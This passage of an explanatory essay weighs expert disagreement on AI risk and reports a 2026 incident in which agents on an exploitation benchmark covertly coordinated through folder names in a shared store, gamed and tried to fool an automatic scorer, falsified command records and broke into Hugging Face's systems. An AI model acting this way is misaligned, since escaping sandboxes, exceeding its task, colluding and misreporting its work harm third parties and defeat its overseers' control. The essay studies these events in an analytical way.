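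Someone who badly wants the cures AI might bring could be tempted to underestimate the danger, because admitting a 10 per cent risk would make it awkward to keep pursuing AI. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that misbehaving AI can always be turned off, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. But people may also want AGI soon because they believe it is easy to turn off.

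### Money, careers and self-image

In the same 2023 essay, Bengio wonders how generally rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly. He looks for the answer partly in psychology, beginning with his own. He had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* by 2019 and understood its arguments "intellectually", but kept feeling good about his own work and "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and then he began to doubt whether the work he had built his career on was good for humanity.

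He thinks most researchers want to see themselves as good people who contribute something useful. The thought that their work could be greatly destructive hurts, so they are tempted to brush it aside or find a reassuring argument. He writes that he sometimes wished he could do this too, but kept thinking of his 20-month-old grandchild.

The same pressures apply to the people who give warnings. A scientist who has publicly warned that humanity is in danger has a reputation and self-image to protect, and would be embarrassed to announce that there was no need to worry. Warnings bring attention and sometimes money, as they have for Bengio's LawZero. Love for a grandchild can make someone face a danger honestly, but it can also make a remote danger feel close. Bengio says that people on both sides, including himself, should examine the emotions behind their certainty and watch for confirmation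 bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and self-serving bias.

Hinton and LeCun have been less even-handed. Hinton says that people's instincts about the risk tend to agree with their financial interests. LeCun told Forlini that followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes AI risk very seriously, have a "paranoia" that leads them to make bad decisions in AI laboratories. Some AI researchers have sought counselling because they fear that their work could cause serious harm, but their distress does not show whether the fear is justified, because anyone who sincerely believed that their employer might kill everyone would be distressed.

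It is easier to judge whether self-interest shapes a scientist's view of the risk when the pressures on that scientist change. LeCun's view stayed the same after he left Meta, so he probably wasn't just defending Meta's interests, though his new company benefits from the same opinion. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and gave his first number later that year, which suggests that an employer can affect what scientists say without changing what they think. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 went against his earlier career, which makes it hard to explain as self-interest, but he could have been sincere and still wrong.

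Bias would also have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between 20 per cent and 0.01 per cent. If wishful thinking or fear changed each of the three parts of Bengio's formula by a factor of two, the result would change by a factor of eight. To explain the whole gap, bias would have to change each part by a factor of more than twelve.

Bengio also explains the disagreement without blaming anyone. Two AI models can fit the same data equally well and still make very different predictions about cases where they have little data. Similarly, scientists who agree about today's AI may expect very different things from machines much more capable than people. He recommends giving some weight to every view consistent with the facts, including those one disagrees with, and thinks this rules out both certainty of doom and ridicule.

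### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 the scientists got new data from an OpenAI test of tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking, and meant each agent to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They created folders in a shared software store and wrote messages in the folder names. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

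ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and agents given these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check their records to see how they had got the flag, so they spent days working on ways to fool it.

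Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that the attack was an attempt to get hidden answers, but METR found that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in anyway. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the falsifications METR found were small tests.

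Hinton told The Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, but added, "And it's all happened". LeCun told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

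LeCun has a good case about the sandboxes. The store wasn't designed to keep its users' activity apart, so isolating the agents would have required a different setup. But his other claim is wrong if he meant it literally, because each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw. He may be right in a looser sense, since developers train agents to get high scores, and these agents pursued a high score very persistently. That is close to Russell's warning about incomplete objectives, so LeCun's explanation of the break-in supports Russell's argument more than his own.

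Outside experts disagreed in much the same way. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the system hadn't run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI had intended, even without malicious goals. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus found the episode disconcerting but called it a training exercise and not a real-life incident, although the computers the agents broke into were real.

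### What each side would have expected

| What happened | Does it fit Hinton's and Bengio's view? | Does it fit LeCun's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked another company to get a better score | yes, as an instrumental subgoal | yes, given bad sandboxes |
| About 1,200 agents started to cooperate without being told to | yes | not easily, since he expects people to set the goals |
| Agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the restart after a repair | yes | partly, since the repair was inadequate |
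| Some agents risked or ended their own runs to help others | not easily, since they expect self-preservation | neither way |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | better than they feared | yes |
| Hugging Face detected the break-in | yes, for systems this weak | yes |

The third row refers to an earlier failure that OpenAI had noticed. At the end of June, agents had gained full control of the same store and were using it to leave messages. OpenAI paused several tests, worked on the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July. It started new tests the next day, and other agents soon found another way to communicate. LeCun expects engineers to learn from small failures, and OpenAI's engineers tried to, but they fixed only part of the problem.

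The other side has trouble explaining the agents that gave up their own runs. An agent that cared only about its own score should have protected its chance of getting one. METR describes agents that tried to crash their own target programs so that others could learn from the result, even though this would almost certainly have made them fail. Some of them thought they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. Others may have been following habits from training, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Either way, simple self-preservation doesn't describe their behavior well. Agents that cooperate at the expense of their own survival could still be more dangerous than self-preserving ones, because a group can continue a plan after individual members have stopped.

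The agents mostly aimed their deception at the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is more reassuring about these agents than about stronger ones, because a technique for falsifying records works just as well on a human reader.

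Both views implied that badly contained agents would sometimes escape, so the break-in does little to decide between them. Suppose that an incident like this had a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2026 on Hinton's view and a 30 per cent chance on LeCun's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now put Hinton's at 67 per cent. A better test would be an event that one side thinks very unlikely. If agents kept escaping from well-built sandboxes, or carefully deceived their supervisors for months, that would be hard to explain on LeCun's view. Several years of much more capable agents without serious incidents would count against Hinton's.

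The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the analysis. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that it had lied in its analysis but couldn't rule this out. Because the model wrote some of the records it was checking, it is hard to share Ng's confidence that other AI systems would catch a rogue one. On the other hand, Hugging Face's own AI agents helped its security team detect the intruders, as LeCun would have hoped.

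A sceptic can take all this seriously and still hardly change their overall estimate. In Bengio's formula, the break-in is mainly evidence about C, the careless route. If the sceptic raises C from 0.01 to the worried person's value of 0.3, the result rises only from 0.011 per cent to 0.037 per cent. The sceptic would have to lose confidence in the defences to raise it much further, but in July Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut the agents out while the known damage was still small.
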